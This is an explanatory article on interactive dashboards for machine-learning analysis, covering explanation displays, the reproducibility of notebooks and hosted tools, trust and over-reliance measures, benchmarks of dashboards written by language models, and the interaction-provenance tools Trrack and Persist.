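# Interactive dashboards for analysing AI models: reproducibility and overtrust

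## What an analysis dashboard does, and how trust in it is measured

An analysis dashboard is a page generated by analysis code, with controls that let a viewer change what the code computes or what the page shows. A viewer might drag a slider to move a cut-off, pick a subgroup from a menu, or click on a case to see how a model scored it. People who build machine-learning models use dashboards to look for errors, compare versions of a model, and show results to colleagues who do not write code.

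Researchers ask whether these dashboards make it easier for others to reproduce a result, and whether they lead people to trust a model or a finding more than the evidence warrants. Neither question has an obvious answer, partly because "dashboard", "reproducible" and "trust" each have several meanings.

### From a function to a page with controls

A dashboard runs an ordinary function that takes data and settings, such as a date range or a threshold, and returns a number, a table or a chart for the page to display. When the viewer moves a control, the function runs again with the new setting and the page updates.

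*Using Interact*, a manual page for the ipywidgets library, gives the smallest example. The library adds controls to notebooks, which are documents that mix code, text and output. The programmer writes a function `f(x)` that only returns `x`, and passes it to the library with a starting value of 10. The library makes a slider running from −10 to 30 and calls `f` whenever the viewer moves it. A starting value of `True` produces a checkbox instead, and a list of words produces a menu. If `f` is replaced with a function that fits a model and returns its error rate, the slider controls an analysis.

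Tools differ in how much code they rerun when a user changes a control. Streamlit, a Python library, reruns the script from top to bottom after every interaction, according to its *App model summary*. A cache avoids rerunning slow functions, and session state keeps values between runs. Shiny, from the company Posit, began as a tool for the statistical language R and tracks which code depends on which control. Grolemund (2015), in *How to understand reactivity in R*, explains the mechanism with one slider and one printed number. When the printing code reads the slider's value, it registers an instruction to run again if the value changes. Moving the slider adds that instruction to a queue on the server. The server runs only what is in the queue, and the printing code registers a new instruction when it reads the new value. A page with hundreds of charts can therefore respond to one slider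 by redrawing only the charts that use it.

The difference can affect the results. *Reruns in Streamlit*, a short worked example, has a page with random numbers and an unrelated slider. Dragging the slider changes the numbers because the whole script runs again and draws new ones. Similarly, if a dashboard randomly splits its data into training and test sets, a viewer who adjusts a chart's width could change the model's accuracy, unless the programmer has fixed the random seed (the starting number that determines the random sequence) or cached the split.

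Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues developed the What-If Tool at Google and describe it in *The What-If Tool* (2019). Using it takes hardly any programming. The user supplies a trained model and a sample of data, and the tool sends cases to the model and displays the model's outputs. It doesn't examine the model's internals, so it works with almost any kind of model. Users can sort and colour the cases, split the results by sex and race together, or state how much worse a false alarm is than a miss and have the tool find the best threshold for that weighting.

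A person who works this way is a human in the loop, someone who inspects, labels, corrects or decides before anyone uses a result. What that person can do varies a great deal. The author of a notebook can rewrite the function behind the slider, while a visitor to a Shiny page can usually use only the controls that its author chose. Users do not always welcome more controls. In an early version of the What-If Tool, moving a threshold instantly rearranged all the data points on the screen. Users found the constant movement and the delay confusing, so the designers replaced that view with steadier tables and curves.

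### The displays that explain a model

Many dashboards for machine learning contain the same few displays. The most common is a feature importance chart, which shows how much each input (a "feature") contributed to a model's predictions. The chart can cover a single prediction or an average over a whole dataset.

SHAP is a widely used way of calculating such scores, based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a model predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic, and its average score is 0.40. For one passenger, the score is 0.50 given only the age, 0.60 given only the fare, and 0.80 given both. If age is added first, it contributes 0.10 and the fare contributes 0.30. If the fare is added first, it contributes 0.20 and age contributes 0.20. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so age gets 0.15 and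 the fare gets 0.25, which together account for the increase from 0.40 to 0.80. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so software often has to approximate the scores. A large score for the fare means that the fare strongly affected the model's prediction, but it doesn't prove that an expensive ticket saved anyone.

SHAP comes in after the fact, to account for a model too complicated to read. A generalized additive model, or GAM, is simple enough to read directly. It computes its score as a sum,

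score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(fare) + …,

where b is a constant and each f is a curve learned from the data. (For a yes-or-no outcome, a further fixed formula turns the sum into a probability.) Drawing the curves shows the model in full. That is the attraction of what Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, call glassbox models, in contrast to black boxes that need a separate explainer. They also cite an objection by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that explanations added afterwards may not faithfully represent what a black box does.

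A partial dependence plot shows how a prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For a given case, the What-If Tool plots the model's score at ten evenly spaced values of a numeric feature between the lowest and highest in the data. It can also average these curves over every case in the dataset. The average is easier to read but can hide differences between cases. If a feature raises the score for half the cases and lowers it equally for the rest, the averaged line is flat.

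What-if editing is the most hands-on of these displays: the viewer changes a value in one case and reruns the model. Wexler and colleagues demonstrate it on census records, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person with a capital gain of $3,411, the network's score was 0.336. Raising the gain to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991 and flipped the prediction.

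The tool also has a button that finds the nearest counterfactual, meaning the most similar person in the data for whom the model predicted the opposite. (It measures similarity by adding up the differences across all features, after scaling each numeric one by its spread.) That person was slightly younger, worked longer hours, and had a capital gain of zero, so apparently a high predicted income can go with either a large gain or none. The partial dependence plot showed that the network had learned to associate small gains with lower income and large gains with higher income, while a gain of zero, which 90% of the records contain, did not lower the prediction. Someone who had stopped after the first edit would have inferred a simple rule that the model does not follow.

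Kaur and colleagues give an example of the same trap. A model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger on the Titanic survived. The prediction would reverse if the passenger had a family of five instead of three, or had paid $10 instead of $52.55. Changing the age to 70 sounds as if it should also reverse the prediction, since older passengers survived less often, but it doesn't, because the passenger travelled first class.

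Whether a viewer can find this out depends on what the page lets them do. The SHAP package, used alone, produces pictures. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an explanation dashboard built for an experiment on loan decisions. It had five tabs, and participants could open whichever they liked. On the partial dependence tab they picked a feature from a menu, and on the what-if tab they could edit the applicant's details and get a new prediction. The other three tabs took no input. They showed SHAP scores, the smallest change that would flip the prediction, and the path through a decision tree. Much of what a participant sees may therefore be a still picture even on an interactive dashboard, and an experiment that uses only still pictures gives little evidence about the effect of controls.

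### The case for dashboards and the worry about them

The argument for dashboards is that they help people notice things that summary figures hide. Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher at a large technology company who loaded 2,000 cases and a model already in production, edited some values by hand, and then looked at the partial dependence plots. For one feature, which the researcher expected to matter a good deal, the line was completely flat in every case. A bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in production, and nobody had noticed for some time. An engineer, also at a large technology company, was comparing two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement, and saw that one version's predictions were almost always higher. The code that prepared that version's data had swapped the first and last measurements. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because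 the same faulty code had prepared the test data. Neither user was looking for a particular bug, and both could investigate an odd-looking chart within minutes, without writing a new analysis for each guess.

The same ease may produce confidence faster than understanding. Kaur and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people, including data scientists, over-trusted interpretability tools and took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate. When a viewer tries forty filters, some of the patterns that appear will be false discoveries, meaning noise that looks like a finding. The viewer may also be unable to show anyone else how a chart was produced. In *Reproducible Shiny apps with shinymeta*, the Shiny developer Carson Sievert (2020) told an audience of Shiny users that choosing an interactive tool over reproducible code always sacrifices reproducibility.

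### What it takes to get the same result again

Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a US expert committee, distinguishes it from replicability, which means getting consistent results in a new study with new data. The committee asks researchers to share their input data, their methods (in executable form if possible) with all parameters, and a description of the computing environment, such as the operating system and software library versions.

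For a dashboard it helps to list one more thing separately. Suppose a colleague reports that a model's error rate is 12% for women over 60. To see that figure again, a second person needs:

- the data as they stood on that day, since many databases keep growing and the same query returns different records a month later;
- the code that filtered them and computed the error;
- the software environment, because a newer version of a library may calculate or round differently;
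- the state, meaning the settings, filters and selections in force when the dashboard showed the figure.

In a script, the state is part of the code, so a reader can see the line that selects women over 60. On a dashboard, the state comes from the viewer's clicks and disappears when the browser tab closes, unless someone has arranged to save it.

Shiny offers a partial remedy, which Chang (2019) describes in *Bookmarking state*. A Shiny page can write the positions of its controls into a web address, so that anyone who opens the address gets the same settings. This restores the page correctly if the controls alone determine what it shows, but it may not if the result depends on the order of earlier clicks or on random numbers without a fixed seed. The bookmark never includes passwords, and it includes uploaded files only if the server stores the state. Even a perfect bookmark saves only the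 state, not the other items on the list. Posit acknowledges this limit in the summary of a 2019 conference talk, which describes the program logic as "still locked behind a user interface".

The committee often expects the second result to be numerically identical to the first. It accepts small differences where there is a reason for them, for instance when many processors add the same figures in a different order and so round differently. In several systematic efforts to reproduce computed results, more than half the attempts failed, mainly because the original researchers had not supplied enough detail about their data, code and workflow.

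Reproducing a result does not show that it is correct. As the National Academies point out, someone who re-runs faulty code will get the same wrong answer. The swapped health measurements would have come out swapped every time. Having the code and data gives a second person the chance to find the fault, but only helps if they look for it.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is a person's attitude to a model or tool, while reliance is what the person does with its output. In *Trust in automation*, a review that later work draws on heavily, Lee and See argue that trust guides how far people rely on a system that is too complicated to understand fully. The connection is loose enough that researchers need to measure both.

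Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of these questionnaires, discusses a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on it. The review adds that a high or low score does not by itself show good judgment. A person who gives top marks to a poor model has the same score as someone who gives them to an excellent one, but only the first shows overtrust, which is more trust than the quality of the model or tool justifies.

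People can also rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, in part because social barriers kept them from consulting the experts. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance.

Measuring reliance requires counting how often a user follows a model's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. For example, if a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80, a user might follow it on 72 of those 80 and on 14 of the 20 errors.

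| | User follows the model | User rejects the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Model is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Agreement, the share of all cases in which the user's final answer matches the model's, is 86% (86 of 100). Over-reliance, the share of the model's errors that the user accepts, is 70% (14 of 20). Under-reliance, the share of the model's correct answers that the user rejects, is 10% (8 of 80).

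Agreement alone reveals little about how well a user relies on the model. A second user who followed all 80 correct answers and only 6 of the errors would also have 86% agreement, but with 30% over-reliance and no under-reliance. That user would make 94 correct decisions, compared with 78 for the user in the table and 80 for the model alone.

The table still leaves out what the user thought before seeing the advice. If the user had already made the same mistake as the model, accepting its error may not be reliance at all. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them dealt with this by asking for a decision twice, before the advice and after it. Suppose the user in the table did so, and had at first agreed with the model on 9 of its errors and on 60 of its correct answers. That leaves 31 disagreements:

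- On the other 11 errors the user started out right, then gave way on 5 and held firm on 6.
- On the other 20 correct answers the user started out wrong, then switched to the model's answer on 12 and refused on 8.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for such cases. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the user changes to the model's answer, here 17 of 31, or 55%. Relative AI reliance is the same share among only the disagreements in which the model was right, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user kept their answer, among only the disagreements in which the user was right, here 6 of 11, or 55%. A user who always settled on the correct answer would score 100% on both relative measures.

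The meaning of "over-reliance" depends on the method. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses it only for cases in which the user starts with the right answer and abandons it for the model's wrong one. By that definition, the user over-relied in 5 of 11 possible cases, or 45%. By the broader definition, the same decisions show over-reliance on 70% of the model's errors. Over-reliance rates from two experiments may therefore not be comparable until it is clear which cases each one counted. Unless a result specifies otherwise, the broader definition is the more useful default because it measures how many of the model's errors get past the person who is supposed to catch them.

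These measures come from a fairly narrow kind of experiment. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices, and 7 used a simulated model instead of a real one. All of the measures require advice that a person can accept or reject and a correct answer to check it against. An analyst exploring a dashboard often has neither, and instead draws a conclusion from a chart without a known answer to compare it with.

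To study overtrust in a dashboard, an experimenter has to know the correct answers in advance. Kaur and colleagues gave people who work with machine learning a notebook and asked them questions about the data and the model, so that the researchers could score their answers. *Knowing About Knowing* asks participants to estimate how many of their decisions were correct, then subtracts the number that were. A person who estimates 9 and got 6 right has overestimated by 3, which a questionnaire about trust would not have shown.

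## Re-running the code behind published results

Many dashboards begin as notebooks, which are easier to check than dashboards because a computer can run them from top to bottom without user input. If a notebook fails to run, a dashboard built from it will probably fail too, before anyone uses its controls.

Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tried to re-run thousands of notebooks linked to biomedical papers. All were in the format used by Jupyter, a popular free notebook program. The study used software to find the notebooks, run them and compare the results, and had no human participants.

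### How many notebooks still ran

The software searched PubMed Central, a US archive of biomedical papers, for papers that mention both Jupyter and GitHub, a website where researchers share code. It followed the GitHub links and downloaded every project still available. For Python notebooks, it set up a clean environment with the Python version named in the notebook and installed the libraries listed in the project's requirements files. It then ran every cell once from top to bottom and compared the new output with the output saved in the original file.

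Samuel and Mietchen ran the whole procedure twice. A 2022 preprint used figures from the first run, in February 2021. The full study is based on the second run, from March to May 2023, when the archive held many more papers with notebooks.

| Stage | Full study (2023 run) | Smaller first version (2021 run) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,467 | 1,419 |
| Projects with at least one notebook | 2,660 | 1,117 |
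| Notebooks | 27,271 | 9,625 |
| Notebooks in Python | 22,578 | 8,160 |
| Notebooks the software tried to re-run | 15,817 | 4,169 |
| Libraries installed successfully | 10,388 | 2,684 |
| Ran without error | 1,203 | 396 |
| Same results as the original | 879 | 245 |
| Different results | 324 | 151 |

Of the notebooks that the software tried to run in 2023, 7.6% ran to the end and 5.6% gave the original results. In 2021, the shares were 9.5% and 5.9%.

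Most failures involved libraries. In the full study, libraries failed to install for 5,429 notebooks, about a third of those tried. The researchers found no badly written requirements files among them and suspect the listed libraries' own dependencies. Another 9,100 notebooks got past installation but then stopped with an error. In 6,588 of these (72%), Python could not find or load a library that the code used, mainly because of missing dependencies. In 1,249, Python could not find a file, which happens when authors leave data out of the project or use a path that exists only on their own computer. In 390, the code used an undefined variable.

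None of this shows that the published results were wrong. A programmer could probably repair many of these notebooks by installing one missing library, which the software did not attempt. The 879 notebooks reproduced with no human help, and more would surely reproduce with an hour's work, though nobody knows how many. When Samuel and Mietchen re-ran their own code after two years, they had to fix outdated functions and conflicting libraries.

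Published code often fails to reproduce its results outside biomedicine too. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites a study of public notebooks on GitHub in which 24.11% of the notebooks ran and 4.03% gave the same results.

The 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results are in one way more troubling, because no error message alerts the reader. Only one of them came with a requirements file, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that matched. (The abstract says all 15,817 notebooks had declared their libraries, but the detailed results include many that had not.) Without a list of libraries, the software installed a standard set, whose versions may have differed from the author's. The researchers' main explanation is this difference in versions, which is plausible, but the notebooks with different results were also older. Of these, 85% used Python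 3.6 or 2.7, compared with only 7% of the matching ones. The comparison also counted even a changed cell number as a difference, so some of the 324 may match the original in every way that matters scientifically.

Samuel and Mietchen mention other possible causes: random numbers, data that had changed, and cells the author had run twice or in a different order.

### Hidden state

A notebook consists of cells, short blocks of code that the author can run in any order and as often as they like. Running a cell changes the variables in the computer's memory, and those variables stay there even if the author later edits or deletes the cell. *Plainbook* (2026), which presents a notebook for people who do not read code, uses the established name for such leftovers, hidden state. (It differs from a dashboard's state, which the viewer can usually see.)

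Three cells are enough to show the problem:

1. `scores = [0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9]`
2. `cutoff = 0.5`
3. `sum(s > cutoff for s in scores)`

The third cell counts the scores above the cut-off. The author runs all three cells and gets 2. The author then changes the cut-off to 0.3 and runs cells 2 and 3 again, and the answer becomes 3. Finally, the author types 0.5 back into cell 2, forgets to re-run the cells, and saves. The saved notebook shows a cut-off of 0.5 and an answer of 3, but anyone who runs it from the top will get 2.

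The code contains no mistake. Jupyter numbers each run, so the cells would be numbered 1, 4 and 5. A careful reader might notice the gap but could not tell from it what the author ran in between. If the author had deleted cell 2 instead of editing it, cell 3 would have kept working until the session ended, then failed for everyone else with the undefined-variable error that stopped 390 notebooks in the re-run study.

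*FlowBook* (2026) formally models a notebook as code, outputs and a hidden store of variables. It calls the notebook output-consistent if the displayed outputs are those that a run from top to bottom would produce, as readers would like to assume. The simplest way to ensure this is to clear the memory and run every cell. *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions* (2020) quotes the slogan "restart and run all or it didn't happen". Rerunning everything is tedious when a cell takes an hour to train a model, so people skip it.

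Reactive notebooks track which code depends on which, as Shiny does, and automatically re-run the cells affected by a change. In the example, the notebook records that cell 3 reads the variable that cell 2 sets, so when the author changes the cut-off back to 0.5, cell 3 runs again and the answer returns to 2. Well-known examples are marimo for Python, Observable for JavaScript, and IPyflow, which adds this feature to Jupyter.

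The protection has gaps, which Lu, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?*, set out to find. Suppose a fourth cell contains `scores.append(0.7)`. It makes the existing list longer without giving it a new definition, and it makes the list longer again each time it runs. The guarantees of marimo and Observable do not cover changes of this kind to data from an earlier cell, but both systems let the user make them. IPyflow tries to follow them. Lu and colleagues tested it on 38 edits to 12 notebooks from machine-learning conferences. (They had looked at about 100 notebooks, and dropped the rest because of conflicting libraries, missing data or a need for special graphics hardware.)

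IPyflow left the notebook inconsistent after 4 of the 33 edits it should have been able to handle. In one case, a function deleted rows from a table, and the cells further down kept their old results. IPyflow also reran 2.8 times as many cells as necessary on average, which wasted about 25 minutes in one notebook. None of the three reactive systems tracks changes to files on disk. Restarting and running everything handled every edit correctly, but ran 3.3 times as many cells as necessary. A reactive notebook makes stale results much less likely while someone is working, but a full run from a clean start is still the better test before publishing.

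### What happens when the dashboard is on a server

A reader who has downloaded a notebook at least has the file. A hosted dashboard runs on someone else's computer, and if that person stops paying for it or leaves the university, the code, data and results may all disappear at once.

The data can also change while the address stays the same, which is harder to notice than a closed server. A page that reads from a live database might show an error rate of 12% in March and 14% in June. A reader who follows the link in a paper could not tell which figure the authors saw, even if the link restores their settings.

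The available survival rates are for web-hosted scientific tools in general, a category that includes dashboards. *Aviator*, which describes a service for monitoring such tools, lists Shiny among the frameworks researchers use to build them.

Kern, Fehlmann and Keller (2020), in *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services*, followed 2,396 tools published from 2010 onwards. Their software requested each tool's front page every day for 133 days in 2020. About 90% of the tools from 2019 and 2020 were reachable, compared with about 50% of those from 2010. Over the whole period, 31% of the tools responded every day, 48.4% on some days and 20.6% never. The median outage lasted one day.

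Kern and colleagues describe this as a half-life of ten years. The figure is a reasonable guess about how a new tool will fare, but it comes from comparing tools of different ages at one time, not from following any tool for ten years. It is also generous, because a tool's front page can load when the analysis behind it no longer works.

Some of the losses were easy to reverse. The researchers picked 47 tools that were less than two years old and had been down for two weeks, and wrote to their authors. Fourteen tools were back within a day, and 51.1% of the 47 eventually returned. Apparently, in many cases nobody had noticed the outage or complained about it.

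Databases seem to last somewhat longer. Friedrichs and Königs keep a hand-checked register of databases covered by the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* (*NAR db status Version 2 and miRNAverse*, 2025). At the start of 2025, 587 of the 2,082 databases were unavailable, up from 466 of 2,025 in 2023. Of the 179 that first appeared in 2007, 95 (53%) were still available.

In *Towards Actionable Visualization*, Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2026) cite their earlier survey of software visualization tools, which had an average lifespan of 3.7 years. Only 26% had public source code, so most left nothing to run once they were gone. They blame incentives, because graduate students built most of the tools to support a particular publication and had little reason to maintain them afterwards. *Challenges and recommendations to improve the installability and archival stability* gives a similar account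 of biology software, which is written by students and postdocs who then move on.

Researchers have started to plan for servers disappearing. *Protocol for integrated phosphoproteomic and proteomic analysis*, a set of instructions for studying proteins in mouse brains, has a troubleshooting entry for this problem, where the first advice is to look for a version that can be installed locally.

### Keeping a dashboard runnable

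Most of these failures have known remedies. *Ten quick tips for developing a reproducible Shiny application* (Brun, Janée and Curty, 2025) collects these remedies for people who make dashboards. Its authors work in a university library's data service and give practical advice.

The easiest remedy is to list every library the code uses, keep the data files inside the project, and refer to them by their path within the project instead of their path on the author's computer. In the re-run study, missing libraries and missing files stopped 7,837 of the 9,100 notebooks that ended in an error.

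A requirements file with the line `pandas` installs whatever version of that library is current, while the line `pandas==1.5.3` fixes the version, which programmers call pinning. In R, the renv package records exact package versions in a file that others can use to rebuild the setup. It does not capture the lower-level software that R relies on, such as linear algebra routines, so Brun and colleagues suggest saving a description of that software in a text file too.

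For data, they recommend depositing a fixed copy in an archive such as Zenodo, which gives it a permanent identifier. The live dashboard can then change without affecting the copy behind the paper. Journal websites are a poor substitute. *Measuring data rot*, a study of data shared by researchers at one university, found that the odds of a dataset still being available fell by 2.6% with each year after publication, and many of the lost files had been on journal sites. Samuel and Mietchen followed the better practice in *FAIR Jupyter*, which offers the re-run data both as a web service that anyone can query and as a download of the whole database. They mention that an earlier service of this kind, with 166 million records about how biomedical studies were done, no longer exists.

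Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, re-ran 443 of the notebooks from the re-run study. This time the software also inferred missing libraries from the code and ran each project in a container, a sealed package of the code and its environment. This fixed 66.7% of the earlier library failures, but 53.7% of the notebooks still reproduced their original output poorly, largely because of other errors and random numbers. Every container used Python 3.10, which cannot run much of the code written for Python 2.7, so a container built by the original author at the time would probably work better than one reconstructed years later.

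A container still needs a computer to run on, whereas an app that runs entirely in the reader's browser needs only a web host to deliver its files. The shinylive package lets Shiny apps run this way. Brun and colleagues tried it on an app with about 30 MB of data and two common packages, and found it too slow and unstable to use, with results that varied between browsers and operating systems. They expect it to improve, but in the meantime they suggest asking whether the page needs Shiny at all. Ready-made interactive charts and tables let a reader zoom, sort and filter without a server, although they cannot run a new analysis.

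### Dashboards written by language models

Language models can now write a dashboard from a description, so it is easy to produce one that nobody has checked. Several groups tested dashboards made this way in 2026.

In *Beyond Static Charts*, Rahman, Kartha and Prince (2026) wrote 3,042 requests for models to build a web page with a chart and suitable controls. Each request included a table of data. To pass, a page had to run, contain the right controls, show real data, and score at least 3 out of 5 for readability, appearance and correctness. Another language model did most of the scoring.

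The researchers tested six commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus) and eight open ones (three sizes of Qwen2.5, two of Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.1 8B, CodeLlama 7B and Mistral 7B). Almost every page ran, but far fewer passed. The pass rate was 41.5% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 12.3% for GPT-4o and 10.9% for the best open model. When the researchers had the model plan the page, compare several designs and repair its own errors, the pass rate rose to 57.4% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 37.4% for GPT-4o.

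A page can look right and still have a menu that isn't connected to anything. Rahman and colleagues studied 1,000 pages that GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Opus had made with the longer procedure. Of these, 502 passed the other tests, and 493 of those (98%) had controls correctly linked to the chart. The linkage count leaves out the other 498 pages, so only 493 of the original 1,000 are known to have both passed and had working controls. The researchers also list disconnected controls among the typical errors they found elsewhere. The 98% is reassuring about pages that have already passed the other tests, but someone who asks a model for a dashboard doesn't know whether theirs would pass.

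Wang and Deng (2026), in *DashArena*, tested newer models on larger dashboards, with tasks based on popular examples from the website Tableau Public. Each model wrote a dashboard and then a script of clicks and selections to demonstrate it, and a browser carried out the script. The share of dashboards that loaded properly and the share that also got through their own script were:

| Model | Loaded | Completed the script |
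|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.2% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.2% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 63.3% | 47.5% |

Wang and Deng also tested individual controls in 100 dashboards that had loaded. Their software changed 340 controls one at a time and checked for any change in the chart data or text elsewhere on the page. None of the controls caused an error. Of the controls that the model had used in its own script, 90.1% had an effect, compared with 86.0% of the rest. Overall, about one control in nine had no detectable effect. This result is probably closer to what an ordinary user would find than the 98% in the other audit, because dashboards only had to load to be included. A viewer who picks a subgroup from a menu that doesn't work and sees the same chart might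 well conclude that the subgroup is no different from everyone else.

A dashboard with working controls can still show wrong numbers. The researchers examined 30 dashboards that had run without faults and found defects in 21. One kind of error occurred when the viewer filtered out a comparison group. The dashboard treated the group as zero and reported a false value.

Wang and Deng also ranked the models by the quality of their dashboards, and GPT-5.5 came first, roughly level with the human-made originals. The ranking is weaker evidence of how well the dashboards work in use than it may seem, because a language model judged them from screenshots and a record of the script. The six people who checked its judgments had the same material and could not operate the dashboards themselves.

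In a third test, models had to explore an existing dashboard and write code to reproduce it. *Dashboard2Code* (Niu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Qwen3-VL models and InternVL3.5-8B on 180 dashboards. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 79.4 out of 100 overall and 64.2 on the dashboards with the most complicated connections between controls and charts.

Newer models than these are already available and may well do better. Even if they made no mistakes, reproducibility would remain a problem, because the same request can produce different code the next day and so isn't enough to recreate the dashboard. Merino and colleagues worry that easy code generation will multiply the number of abandoned and undocumented tools while the old incentives remain in place. When a result matters, researchers need to save the generated code with its data and library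 versions and run it again from a clean start, as they should with code written by hand.

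## Saving a reader's selections and showing alternative analyses

Re-running a notebook from a clean start repeats its code but not a person's mouse actions. If an analyst selects a few odd points in a chart, deletes them and reports the average of the rest, the code contains no record of the deletion. The Visualization Design Lab, a research group that builds tools for interactive charts, notes that later code in a notebook cannot use such a selection, and that the selection disappears when the cell runs again. *Live, Rich, and Composable* (2023) describes a similar limit in Observable, where a viewer's actions in one cell can change another cell's output but have no effect after the notebook reloads.

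To address these problems, some researchers record what the user does so that a computer can repeat it. Others publish many versions of an analysis together so that a reader can see how much the result depends on the author's choices.

### Recording clicks as a branching history

*Trrack* (Cutler, Gadhave and Lex, 2020) is a free library that programmers can add to a web page to record its users' actions. The programmer specifies what makes up the page's state, such as the subgroup, the cut-off and the selected points. Each time a user takes an action that the programmer has chosen to track, Trrack adds an entry to the history with the new state, the type of action and any note the user attaches.

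The history that Trrack records can branch. Suppose a viewer studying a model's errors selects women over 60, sets the cut-off to 0.4, undoes that step and sets the cut-off to 0.6. The undo functions in common web libraries would permanently discard the 0.4 version, but Trrack keeps both versions as branches from the same step. A companion library draws the history as a tree, and the viewer can click on any step to return to it.

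Storing a full copy of the state at every step would take a lot of space. Storing only the actions is more compact, but the page must then replay them one by one to reach a distant step. Trrack stores only what differs between each step and the last full copy, and it stores a new full copy once those differences pass a certain size. If a page has 20 settings and the viewer has changed 2 since the last full copy, the new entry holds 2 values. The page can therefore restore any step from one full copy and one set of differences, however long the history is.

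A viewer can share either the dashboard's current state or its whole history. The page saves the state by writing its settings into the web address, much as a Shiny bookmark does. Cutler and colleagues tested this method with more than 150 settings. The page saves the history by exporting a file or by recording every step in a database.

Someone who opens the address sees one chart with one set of filters, and cannot tell how many filters the sender tried before finding it. The full history includes the abandoned attempts, which a reader needs to judge whether a striking pattern might be a false discovery. Neither the address nor the history preserves the data, because Trrack does not track changes to datasets.

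A newer library, *SuperProvenanceWidgets* (2026), supplies ready-made page controls that track how a person has used them, individually and together, and show that record on the controls themselves.

### Turning a selection into a step that runs again

Gadhave, Cutler and Lex (2024), in *Persist*, use Trrack to bring recorded histories into Jupyter notebooks. Their example is a table of avalanche reports from Utah. An analyst plots the elevation of each avalanche against its thickness and notices some points below 2,000 feet and others above 15,000. The land in Utah lies between about 2,300 and 13,500 feet, so these entries must be wrong. What happens next is:

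1. The analyst drags a box around the bad points and clicks a button to remove them.
2. Persist adds the selection and the removal to a history displayed with the chart.
3. It performs the same operations on the data table in Python and stores the result as a variable, which later cells can use.
4. When the analyst saves the notebook, the file includes the history.
5. A colleague receives the notebook and runs it. Persist starts from the original data, repeats the selection and the removal, and passes the same cleaned table to the later cells.

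The colleague can also click back to the step before the removal, look at the removed points and check whether the conclusion depends on leaving them out. The history does not show why the analyst removed them unless the analyst wrote a note. The colleague needs the data and a working copy of Persist, which runs only in Jupyter.

The variable that holds the cleaned table changes when someone clicks on an earlier step in the history. This creates a new source of hidden state, because results further down the notebook keep their old values until their cells run again. Persist also lets the analyst make a separate table tied to one step, which is a safer basis for a figure in a paper.

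Two earlier systems, B2 and Mage, instead wrote code into the notebook when the user interacted with a chart. Gadhave and colleagues object that this clutters the notebook, and that the code and the chart can stop matching once someone edits the code by hand. However, a reader who knows Python can check the generated code line by line. Gadhave and colleagues had not yet compared Persist with these systems, so it is unclear which approach works better in practice.

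### What the Persist study found

Gadhave and colleagues tested Persist with 11 students who had experience with Python and pandas, its standard library for data tables. Each student worked through seven tasks twice, once with Persist and once by writing pandas code. One round used the avalanche data and the other used video game sales figures. The order and the pairing of tool and data varied between students. Six tasks involved cleaning or changing the data, such as renaming columns, removing outliers or sorting records into categories. The seventh was to answer a question from a chart and was the same in both rounds.

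The participants worked with live notebooks and real controls. They had a 15-minute tutorial on Persist before using it. When writing code, they could search the web or ask ChatGPT for help.

| Result | With Persist | With pandas code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75 | 66 |
| Partly correct | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Skipped | 0 | 8 |
| Total tasks | 77 | 77 |

The students were about three times as fast with Persist on the six data tasks. Persist's accuracy advantage came almost entirely from the eight tasks that students gave up on when they had to write code. On the tasks they attempted, they rarely made mistakes with either tool.

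When the researchers re-ran all the notebooks after the sessions, the 11 Persist notebooks ran without errors. Four of the pandas notebooks did not run all the way through, and one produced the wrong data until the researchers ran a particular cell twice. This is encouraging, but most of the four failures occurred in notebooks with skipped tasks, so they partly reflect unfinished work. The test was also easy, because the researchers ran the notebooks themselves rather than having someone else run them on a different computer years later. Gadhave and colleagues say a larger study is needed to settle the questions of accuracy and reproducibility.

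The speed result is more solid, although the researchers acknowledge that they chose tasks they expected to suit Persist. The students also got faster at writing code with repetition. Their first filter in pandas took 520 seconds on average, but their second took 224 because they copied what they had just written. Some also disliked selecting points by hand when the instructions gave exact limits. One participant, a former data scientist, complained that it was hard to select precisely among crowded points.

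### Lists of points, rules and patterns

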